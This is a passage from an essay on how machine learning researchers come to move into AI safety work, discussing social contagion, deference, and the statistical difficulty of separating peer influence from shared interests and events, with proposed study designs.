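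This qualifies the LinkedIn finding that distant acquaintances were especially useful for finding jobs. One acquaintance is enough to pass on news of a vacancy, but a researcher who needs to see three people make the move first is unlikely to have three acquaintances in the same distant group. Centola and Macy found that as this threshold rises, long ties between otherwise separate groups can slow a behaviour's spread, and that a choice like this spreads better across "wide bridges", where several people in one group know several people in another. An AI safety workshop that invites four members of the same lab might therefore do more to encourage moves into the field than one that invites a single member from each of four labs.

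Later work complicates this advice. *Complex contagions* (2022) argues that wide bridges don't have to be local, because large networks of peers can also form and reinforce each other online. A researcher in a department with no interest in safety could find several like-minded people on a forum. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long ties speed up the spread if people sometimes act with less support than they usually need. A few researchers at different universities who switch without waiting for others could each start a shift locally. Nobody seems to have measured how many contacts a machine learning researcher typically needs before switching, so it isn't clear which result applies.

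### Following people who stay

Following the judgement of others can equally keep a researcher out of AI safety. If Ruth and Anil had both looked into safety and decided to stay in speech recognition, Petra would have stayed too, even if her own impression of safety had been favourable. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a referee who becomes more inclined to reject a paper after learning that two other journals have already rejected it. They suggest that stigma can arise in the same way.

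It is harder to learn from colleagues who stay than from those who leave for a safety team. Leaving shows that someone has made a decision, but a person who stays may have studied the arguments about AI risk and rejected them, or may never have heard them. Someone who assumes that all their colleagues have considered AI risk and dismissed it is inferring far too much from their silence.

A data scientist in Finland has described hearing conflicting views about the dangers of AI from people around her. She had a master's degree in computer science, specialising in machine learning, and her job was building language software. Her professors, whom she respected, had taught her that the real dangers of AI were problems such as bias and surveillance. Then she joined an effective altruism group whose members took extinction seriously. For several years she avoided forming an opinion, telling herself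 first that she hadn't read enough, then that she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem anyway.

Meanwhile, other people were deferring to her. Because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think its risks were important, one friend had begun to take them less seriously. It looked as if she had examined the question and dismissed it, but she had not examined it. This is a small example of the problem with silence, and she could correct it only by admitting how little she had looked into the subject.

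In 2021 she set out to fix this. She finished *Superintelligence*, which made her less worried, and *Human Compatible*, which she found much more credible, and took a course on AI safety. Through the course she looked for people who had worked in machine learning before turning to safety, and asked what had convinced them. She found three, and all of them named *Superintelligence*. Their answers all rested on one book, and it had led her to the opposite conclusion. Most of the believers she knew locally said they had found the problem important before they read much about it.

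The reading didn't settle the matter, and she came to think that part of the obstacle was social. In discussions she had started to act more comfortable with the field's assumptions and slang than she was. This kept the conversation going, but nothing she heard affected what she really thought. She also stood to lose something either way. If AI risk was as serious as her friends said, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong. If it wasn't, the movement she loved had made a huge mistake, and she might have to leave it. She asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she gave up on the question, and after a few hours of talking it was clear they would. She was still undecided at the end of her account.

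Her colleagues and friends pressed her in opposite directions, and she spent years avoiding the subject. Hers is one case, but it shows that opposing pressures don't necessarily cancel out and leave someone free to think.

### Enough of a view to start work

Nanda also nearly stayed out, but because of the opposite advice. People in the field kept telling him to form an "inside view", meaning an argument from reasonable starting points to the conclusion that safety work matters, which he could follow without relying on anyone's authority. He took this to mean that he had to settle whether AI risk was real, and which research agenda was best, before he graduated. Clever people disagreed about both, so the task seemed impossible, and he could go into finance instead.

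He got past this by trying the work. He took a year out and did three safety internships in a row, knowing he could go back to finance if they went badly. He then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah, without being sure it was the best option. He formed his own views gradually, by doing research and asking everyone he met why their work would reduce the risk. Some of those views still depended on other people's judgement, and he thought that was fine.

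Nanda argues for forming a view mainly because it helps researchers do their work, rather than because it makes them right about AI. Researchers struggle to stay motivated by work they don't believe in, and they make dozens of small decisions that require a sense of why the project matters. He gives the example of ten good safety researchers who all believe different things. An outsider with no way to choose between them should give each a 10% chance of being right, but would get very little done by trying to follow all ten. Nanda thinks the outsider does better to pick one, adopt that researcher's way of thinking completely and get on with the research, while remembering that the view is probably wrong.

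For this reason, he tries to keep two opinions, one based on his own judgement and one that also takes into account what everybody else thinks. He uses the second for big decisions. But if he tells a colleague only the second, the colleague may count it as fresh evidence when it is partly based on the colleague's own opinion. Nanda describes a cascade of this kind, in which he works on something because Alice thinks it matters, Bob is doubtful of Alice alone but sees that two people now believe it, and Charlie sees three. Clarke's similar remedy is that people who quote a timeline should say whom they got it from.

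Researchers who defer to others still have to decide whom to trust. Nanda acknowledged that most of the world thought AI safety was nonsense when he wrote, so someone who deferred to the majority would never have entered the field. He judges experts by whether they would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians usually do, because their proofs fail, so he is much slower to disagree with them than with moral philosophers.

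Safety researchers can soon check some of their judgements against results, but not others. An interpretability researcher can test whether a method predicts what a model will do, and forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year soon prove right or wrong. But in February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future before 2100, and nobody will know for a long time how good that estimate was. A machine learning researcher therefore has good reason to trust a colleague's judgement about which methods work, but much less reason to trust it about the odds of catastrophe.

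How easily the researcher can reverse the decision also matters. Someone who takes a three-month fellowship mainly because a trusted friend recommended it will learn a lot even if the friend is mistaken. A student who gives up a funded doctorate on the same recommendation should probably check the friend's reasons first.

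## Measuring influence apart from prior interest and shared events

A friend's advice about AI safety can be good without changing what anyone does. When Anil followed Ruth out of speech recognition, at least four explanations fitted. A larger sample would not settle which was right, even with a record of every machine learning researcher's friends and the date of every switch. Such a record would almost certainly show that people switch more often after their friends have, and all four explanations predict that.

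### A year in which nobody influences anybody

Suppose that researchers never influence one another. In the year after OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November 2022, 30% of researchers in language labs move into safety, each for their own reasons. In robotics labs, where ChatGPT is less relevant to the work, 2% move. If half of all pairs of office mates are in language labs and half are in robotics labs, a researcher whose office mate moved has a 28% chance of having moved too, compared with 14% for a researcher whose office mate stayed. An office mate's move seems to double the chance of moving, but only because most researchers whose office mates moved work on language.

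Knowing when each researcher acted could make a shared reaction to events look even more like influence. If one language researcher tries ChatGPT in its first week and a colleague waits for GPT-4 in March, the colleague will appear to have followed, even if each was responding to a release. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, quote the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in the street who put up their umbrellas at about the same time when a shower starts, reacting to the rain rather than to each other.

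The overall pattern of switching doesn't show whether researchers influenced each other either. New practices often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that this S-shaped curve, often taken as a sign of contagion, can also arise from differences between people. If a product gets steadily cheaper and most people's top price is somewhere in the middle, total sales will follow an S-curve even if no buyer ever meets another. Similarly, if AI improves steadily and each researcher has a point at which it becomes alarming, switches could cluster around the most common point.

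An observer who knows about the shared event can partly correct for it. In the ChatGPT example, comparing language researchers only with other language researchers removes the false effect, because 30% of them move regardless of what their office mates do. But members of a lab also share a funder, a head of department and visiting speakers, and few data sets include those.

### What a friendship reveals

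Friends also resemble each other in ways that nobody has recorded. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of Pat and Lee, two students who became friends because both had recently been injured. Their injuries also changed their weight, so one friend's weight appeared to have affected the other's. A questionnaire about their lasting traits would not have recorded the injuries. Two doctoral students might become friends because both of their theses are going badly, which would also make them unusually open to a new field.

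Shalizi and Thomas show why a larger sample doesn't remove the problem. Ruth's switch is evidence that she has some unmeasured trait. Since people tend to befriend those who are like them, it is also evidence about whether Anil shares that trait, so it helps predict what he will do even if she has no effect on him. Adjusting for age, subject and citations solves this only if they capture either what drew the two together or what makes people switch.

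One test for influence uses one-sided friendships. If Anil names Ruth as a friend but she doesn't name him, influence should run mainly from her to him, so her behaviour should predict his better than his predicts hers. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who had hidden traits and no influence on one another, and repeated the simulation 5,000 times. In about 77% of the runs, the named friends' behaviour still predicted the namers' behaviour better than the reverse, partly because people in the simulation preferred to name friends with middling traits, so those who were named differed systematically from those who named them.

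Copying can also be mistaken for individual judgement. In another simulation, people made a choice at random and then repeatedly copied their friends, who tended to share some fixed trait with them. The trait came to predict the choice, although it had no effect on it. In one run, the link appeared, reversed and reversed again. Suppose that former physicists tend to befriend other physicists, a few of them happen to move into AI safety, and their friends copy them. A survey some years later might find that physicists are unusually likely to work on safety, and this could be wrongly attributed to physics teaching people to take extreme risks seriously.

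### The reflection problem

Even perfect knowledge of everyone's prior interest may not be enough to measure influence. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the economist Charles Manski (1993) asked when an observer can tell whether a group's average behaviour influences its members, and called the difficulty the reflection problem. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, explained the name by describing an observer who sees a person and their mirror image move almost together. The observer can't tell from watching whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both. Some knowledge of optics would help, but watching for longer wouldn't.

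A small version of Manski's model shows how this works for labs. Score each student's prior interest in safety from 0 to 1, and suppose that

student's chance of entering safety = β × (lab's average chance) + γ × (student's own interest)

Here β is the pull of the lab and γ is the effect of the student's own interest. Averaging over everyone in the lab gives

lab's average chance = γ × (lab's average interest) / (1 − β)

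In a social theory, β might be 0.5 and γ 0.2. In a private theory, labmates have no effect, so β is 0, and γ might be 0.4. Both theories predict that a lab with an average interest of 0.5 will send 20% of its students into safety, and that a lab with an average interest of 1 will send 40%. If the students within each lab are all equally interested, these rates are all there is to observe, so no amount of data can distinguish the two theories.

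Labs with both keen and indifferent students help distinguish the social theory from the private one. Suppose half the students in a lab are keen (a score of 1) and half are indifferent (0). The social theory predicts that 30% of the keen students and 10% of the indifferent ones will enter safety, whereas the private theory predicts 40% and 0%. But students may be affected by their labmates' interest, for example through conversations at lunch, whether or not any labmate enters safety. With suitable numbers, this theory predicts the same 30% and 10% as the social theory.

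A funder who is wrong about which of these is true could misjudge the effect of a scholarship. Suppose a scholarship directly leads ten more students in such labs to enter safety. If students respond to what their labmates do, those ten will draw in another ten, for a total of twenty, but if students respond only to how interested their labmates already were, the total stays at ten.

In a 1991 draft of the article, Manski remarked that economists tended to see most supposed social effects as spurious, while sociologists saw them as fundamental. He thought this disagreement could persist because data on behaviour could not readily settle it. People may also keep disagreeing about whether AI safety grew because its arguments were good or because its members all knew each other, for the same reason.

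### A hundred students with safety advisors

Suppose that 40 of 100 doctoral students with safety advisors enter safety research, compared with 5 of 100 similar-looking students with other advisors. From this difference of 35 percentage points, a university might conclude that safety advisors are extremely influential.

But half of the first group arrived already intending to work on safety. Imagine that someone could also see what these students would have done with other advisors:

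| Students with safety advisors | Enter safety with them | Would have entered without them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 who arrived intending to | 35 (70%) | 30 (60%) |
| 50 who did not | 5 (10%) | 2 (4%) |
| All 100 | 40 | 32 |

The advisors added 8 entrants, so they account for 8 of the 35 points. The other 27 come from the kind of student who ended up with a safety advisor. Of the 8 extra entrants, 5 had already intended to work on safety but might not have followed through without support. For students without that intention, the advisors more than doubled the chance of entering, from 4% to 10%, but this added only 3 entrants because the chance started so low.

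Even this calculation could miss some influence. If a student came to care about safety by reading the advisor's papers as an undergraduate, the table counts that as prior interest. The figure of 8 is the effect of having the advisor, given the student's interests on arrival.

In practice, nobody can observe the last column. In a 2006 lecture, Manski recommended starting with what the data show by themselves, then adding assumptions one at a time. From the data alone, anywhere from none to all of the 100 students might have entered safety without their advisors, so the effect could be anything from +40 to −60 points. Assuming that a safety advisor never puts anyone off safety raises the bottom of the range to 0. Assuming also that these students were at least as inclined towards safety as the comparison group means at least 5 of them would have entered anyway, which lowers the top to 35.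 The simple difference between the groups is therefore the largest effect that these fairly mild assumptions permit, though it is easily mistaken for the best estimate.

Asking students about their intentions on arrival would narrow the range, but the estimate could depend too heavily on very few people. If intentions work the same way in the comparison group, where 5 of 100 students entered safety, only about 2 of the 100 had intended to. A researcher could give each of those two a weight of 25, so that the comparison group resembled the students with safety advisors. The estimated effect would then be about 13 points if one of the two entered safety, 37 if neither did, and −12 if both did. A useful study needs many people who wanted to go into safety but didn't get the advisor, place or encouragement that others got.

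### Volunteers who went and volunteers who withdrew

Sociologists had something like this for the American civil rights movement. In the summer of 1964, the Freedom Summer project brought volunteers, many of them students from the North, to Mississippi to work for civil rights at considerable personal risk. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), Doug McAdam used the project's application files to compare 720 people who went with 241 who applied but didn't turn up.

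McAdam therefore compared applicants who went with applicants who did not, because the general public differed from activists in almost every way. Both groups had cared enough to apply, but those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. McAdam argues that sharing the movement's values inclines people to take part, and that experience and supportive contacts help them act on those values.

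This fits the gap between accepting arguments about AI risk and acting on them. It also suggests studying people who win a place on a safety fellowship and turn it down. But McAdam couldn't assign friends at random. Applicants with more friends in the project may also have been more committed in ways their applications didn't show, and some friends probably applied together because they already planned to go. The study also concerns people who had already volunteered, so it can't show how they became interested. And a summer in Mississippi was dangerous but short, whereas a move into AI safety is meant to last and mostly puts income and reputation at risk.

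McAdam later used the files to study whether taking part had lasting effects. According to a French review in Contretemps, he asked whether that summer led volunteers to join the later student, anti-war and feminist movements, or whether they were already the kind of people who would join. The same question applies to fellowship alumni, but MATS has published career figures only for people it admitted.

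### Advisors, colleagues and patents

The closest research on advisors is about commercial science. At universities that patent a lot, about 4% of PhD graduates become inventors, compared with 23% of those whose advisors are prolific inventors. This raw difference is large, like the one between 40 and 5, and could have the same explanation.

In *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) used records of academic biomedical scientists' training and careers to try to isolate the advisor's influence. They started from the idea that young scientists choose advisors for the few things that matter most to the relationship, perhaps the lab's topic and reputation, and are then exposed to the advisor's other attitudes. If hardly anyone chooses an advisor because of the advisor's interest in patents, a later similarity in their patenting is better evidence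 of influence.

Liu and colleagues allowed for the possibility that patents influenced scientists' choice of advisor, and corrected for it in two ways. They weighted the scientists so that those with patenting and non-patenting advisors had similar recorded characteristics. They also used an instrumental variable, which affects the kind of advisor people get but has no other effect on their careers. In AI safety, the instrument might be a professor's sabbatical. Suppose that a safety professor takes on 30% of a department's new students in ordinary years and 10% in sabbatical years, and that 12% of students from ordinary years later enter safety, compared with 10.4% from sabbatical years. The share of students who had the professor differs by 20 percentage points and the share who enter safety differs by 1.6 points, so having the professor raises a student's chance of entering safety by 1.6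 / 0.20, or 8 percentage points. The calculation fails if the sabbatical affected students' careers in some other way, for instance because the professor's reading group stopped meeting that year.

After these corrections, and with supporting qualitative evidence, Liu and colleagues concluded that young scientists do adopt their advisors' orientation towards commercial science. The finding applies best to students who chose an advisor for some other reason, such as those who joined Bengio's lab for deep learning before he turned to safety. A student who applies to a safety lab in 2026 has probably chosen the advisor for safety itself, so the finding applies poorly in that case. Patenting is also a smaller change than moving into AI safety, because a biologist can patent a discovery and continue the same research, while someone who switches to AI safety has to give up most of an earlier topic.

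Colleagues in a department may have a similar effect. In *Academic Entrepreneurs*, Bercovitz and Feldman (2008) tracked 1,780 faculty members at the medical schools of Duke and Johns Hopkins to see who took part in technology transfer, which turns university research into commercial products. Participation depended on the norms where people had trained and on what they saw their leaders and similar colleagues doing. Some took part only symbolically. Some machine learning researchers likewise redescribe an existing topic as AI safety, so counting papers that mention safety could greatly exaggerate how far a department has moved into the field.

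The reflection problem is a serious worry in studies of colleagues, because they share a head of department, a budget and often a type of research with similar commercial prospects. Colleagues can also change one another's opportunities without changing any attitudes. Stuart and Ding (2006), in *When Do Scientists Become Entrepreneurs?*, examined whether being close to colleagues in commercial science made university life scientists more likely to found a biotechnology company or join the scientific advisory board of one. Joining a board requires an invitation, which a colleague with commercial ties may arrange. Similarly, referrals to a lab's safety team could make researchers with colleagues in AI safety more likely to move into the field, even if they were convinced of its importance years earlier.

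### The doctors and the antibiotic

The sociologists Coleman, Katz and Menzel produced what became the standard example of social contagion in a profession. They studied how doctors in four small Illinois cities took up tetracycline, an antibiotic launched in November 1953, and concluded that its use had spread through contact between colleagues. Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalyzed the data on the study's 125 doctors and included advertising, which earlier analyses had left out.

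Drug companies advertised tetracycline heavily. Lederle, the first to sell it, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week, and its salesmen also visited doctors. Van den Bulte and Lilien measured advertising by counting pages in three magazines widely read by doctors, and assumed that the effect of each page faded by a quarter every month.

A study of doctors' decisions to adopt a drug used four measures of their exposure to colleagues who already prescribed it. When the researchers left advertising out of the analysis, the most exposed doctors had roughly two to three times the odds of adopting the drug that unexposed doctors had, on every measure. When they included advertising, none of the four exposure effects remained statistically significant, and two turned slightly negative.

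Even so, the 125 doctors may have influenced each other, and decades of research have not settled whether they did. Lederle's advertising and doctors' exposure to colleagues rose over the same months, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, so their effects were hard to separate. The advertising figure was also the same for every doctor in a given month, so it could have reflected anything else that grew over time. A later reanalysis, which gave each city and month its own baseline, found that doctors' networks did contribute to adoption and called the advertising result misleading.

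In a similar test, Iyengar and colleagues (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, still found contagion in the spread of another new product after controlling for marketing. The amount of contagion depended on how much earlier adopters used the product. If something similar holds in AI safety, a colleague who works on it full time may influence others differently from one who writes a single safety paper.

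The warning about missing variables clearly applies to AI safety, where the effects of ChatGPT, new funding and years of alarming news could be mistaken for peer influence, as the effects of Lederle's salesmen were. The finding of weak contagion is harder to apply. Van den Bulte and Lilien expected little contagion because tetracycline closely resembled drugs that doctors already used, showed results quickly and brought prescribers little status. Moving into safety is a much less certain and more public choice, so colleagues' opinions and examples could matter more.

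### Why the social share can exceed 100%

If Anil needed both Ruth and a year of worrying news, his switch can't be divided between them. The same problem arises in measuring how much of a whole field's switching is due to social influence, even with perfect data. Suppose 100 researchers have switched and we know exactly what each of them needed. Sixty needed both a convincing argument and a personal contact. Twenty needed only the argument, and 10 needed only the contact. For the remaining 10, either would have been enough.

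Of these 100 switches, 70 would not have happened without the contacts and 80 without the arguments. Contacts were therefore responsible for 70% of the switching and arguments for 80%. These shares add up to 150% because the 60 people who needed both count towards each one.

The total can also fall below 100%. If all 100 had both an argument and a contact but needed only one of them, removing either one alone would have prevented no switches. Each would have a share of zero, although removing both would have prevented every switch.

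The shares can be forced to add up, for example by splitting the credit equally whenever contacts and arguments were both needed or either would have been enough. In the original example, contacts then get 45% and arguments 55%. But this is a bookkeeping rule and doesn't help with any practical question. A funder who wanted to know what would happen if those contacts disappeared would need the figure of 70.

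"Contacts" is also vague. If a researcher loses one friend who works on safety, another may raise the subject a month later. Losing every such friend is a much bigger change, and losing the whole community would also remove most of the papers, teams and jobs that made Alex Irpan's move from robotics possible. The social share grows as "contacts" is defined more broadly, even though the researchers and their reasons stay the same.

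### Asking the switchers

Because behaviour alone reveals so little, Manski concluded in a 1991 draft that experiments and people's own statements must remain important sources of evidence. Researchers' accounts of how they entered AI safety can reveal things that a network diagram can't, such as that a conversation took place or that a researcher made up their mind before meeting anyone in the field. These accounts are much less reliable on how much any of it mattered.

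In the tetracycline study, the apparent influence of colleagues depended on what doctors were asked. When doctors named the original influence on their decision, 57% credited drug company salesmen and 7% credited colleagues. When they named the strongest influence, salesmen fell to 38% and colleagues rose to 20%. Colleagues were the most common last source of information before doctors adopted the drug, at 28%, compared with 5% for salesmen. Similarly, in surveys of effective altruists, the apparent importance of personal contact depended on whether people were asked about first hearing of the movement or getting involved in it.

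Memory also introduces errors. Successful researchers have told the story of their move many times, and each telling probably makes it tidier. Even careful people revise their accounts, as Bengio did when he later gave emotion a larger role in his change of mind.

What researchers credit for their move into AI safety also depends on the audience. A researcher who credits a book in public may credit the mentors on a fellowship's feedback form. These pressures bias accounts in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

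Even researchers who remember their move into AI safety perfectly and describe it honestly can't observe what they would have done without a particular colleague, mentor or community. Young people deciding whether to stay in education, whom Manski calls "adolescent econometricians" in the 2006 lecture, face much the same problem. They can see how life turned out for friends who stayed or left, but not how it would have turned out if those friends had chosen differently.

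Interviewers could avoid some of this by asking who told a researcher about a job or who read the application, instead of how much a friend influenced them. They could also check the answers against emails and talk to the friend. Asking people before they know how things will turn out would be better still. McAdam's application files were valuable partly because the applicants filled them in before the summer began.

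### Tests for AI safety

The best test would assign social ties at random, as researchers have done in studying entrepreneurship. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned each student a mentor who was or was not an entrepreneur. Students with entrepreneur mentors became more likely to choose entrepreneurial careers, particularly if their parents were not entrepreneurs. Prior interest and shared events can't explain the difference, because the two groups were alike on average at the start and lived through the same year. But all the students had ended up in an entrepreneurship class, so the result may not apply to people who would never have taken one.

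A university could do the same with students who have no firm research topic, giving some a safety researcher as a second mentor and others an equally experienced mentor from another field. To test whether people need several colleagues to move with them, workshop organisers could randomly choose which labs get four invitations and which get one. Neither experiment would require anyone to give up an advisor or a funded place.

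Fellowships already turn away most applicants, so a study could compare people just above the cut-off for a place with those just below it, without needing a lottery. The two groups should be very similar, so a sharp difference in later careers at the cut-off is probably due to the fellowship. Economists have used this design, called regression discontinuity, to evaluate grants from Chile's national research fund. It is harder to apply to MATS, where each mentor ranks applicants separately and there is no single cut-off. A study could instead compare the last applicant each mentor accepted with the first one that mentor turned down.

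With about 100 mentors, one cohort might supply 100 such pairs. If 70% of the accepted applicants and 55% of the others later worked on safety, a study would need about 160 people in each group, or fewer than two cohorts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were instead 40% and 32%, it would need about 560 in each group, or roughly two years of cohorts at the present rate of three a year.

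Many applicants who just missed a place at MATS will have joined another fellowship, so comparing them with MATS participants would measure the advantage of MATS over the next best option. Even if that advantage were small, mentoring could still be very effective. Nearly all applicants already want to work on safety, so the study would provide little evidence about how people come to want this.

When an advisor turns to safety, the advisor's existing students offer a better chance to study influence on people who did not seek out safety research. Suppose that safety papers rise from 5% to 25% of these students' papers after the change. Over the same years, they rise from 5% to 17% among students in similar labs whose advisors did not change direction. That 12-point rise reflects ChatGPT and everything else that affected both groups. Subtracting it from the first group's 20-point rise leaves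 8 points for the advisor's change.

This comparison works only if the two sets of labs would otherwise have followed the same path. They might not have, because a lab whose advisor turns to safety may have had more students who were already worried, and one of them may have helped persuade the advisor, as Krueger tried to do in Montreal. If the students' papers were already shifting before the advisor moved, the comparison would overstate the advisor's effect. It would also help to exclude papers the advisor co-wrote, since those reflect the advisor's interests as much as the student's, and to check what jobs the students later took. The estimate would be rough because there have been few well-documented turns like Bengio's and Bowman's.

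Co-author networks would provide far more people. Papers list names and dates, so an analyst could find researchers who had written together on topics other than safety and check whether one was more likely to move into safety after the other had. The analyst should exclude joint safety papers when identifying these pairs, because a single one would count as both evidence of the tie between two researchers and the first sign of a move.

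The analyst could use later co-authors as a check. Two people who first write together in 2025 were probably similar in 2022, but they may not yet have met. If researchers' moves into AI safety are as closely related to those of future co-authors as to those of existing ones, similarity is the better explanation. A closer relationship with existing co-authors' moves suggests influence. Shalizi and Thomas describe a related approach, in which the analyst adds someone who is just as similar but could not have had any influence. They also suggest using network clusters as a rough guide to hidden similarity. Here, the analyst would compare researchers from the same close-knit group, some of whom had a co-author who moved and some of whom didn't. Both methods would miss the influence of friends who never wrote a paper with anyone in the study.

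Some studies in AI safety already use parts of these designs. Field randomly assigned reading passages to AI experts, but measured the effect of five minutes of reading rather than of a relationship. BlueDot recorded its students' intentions before the course, but followed only people it had admitted. The easiest improvement would be for fellowships to ask all applicants what they plan to do and whom they know in the field, then look everyone up two years later, including those they rejected.
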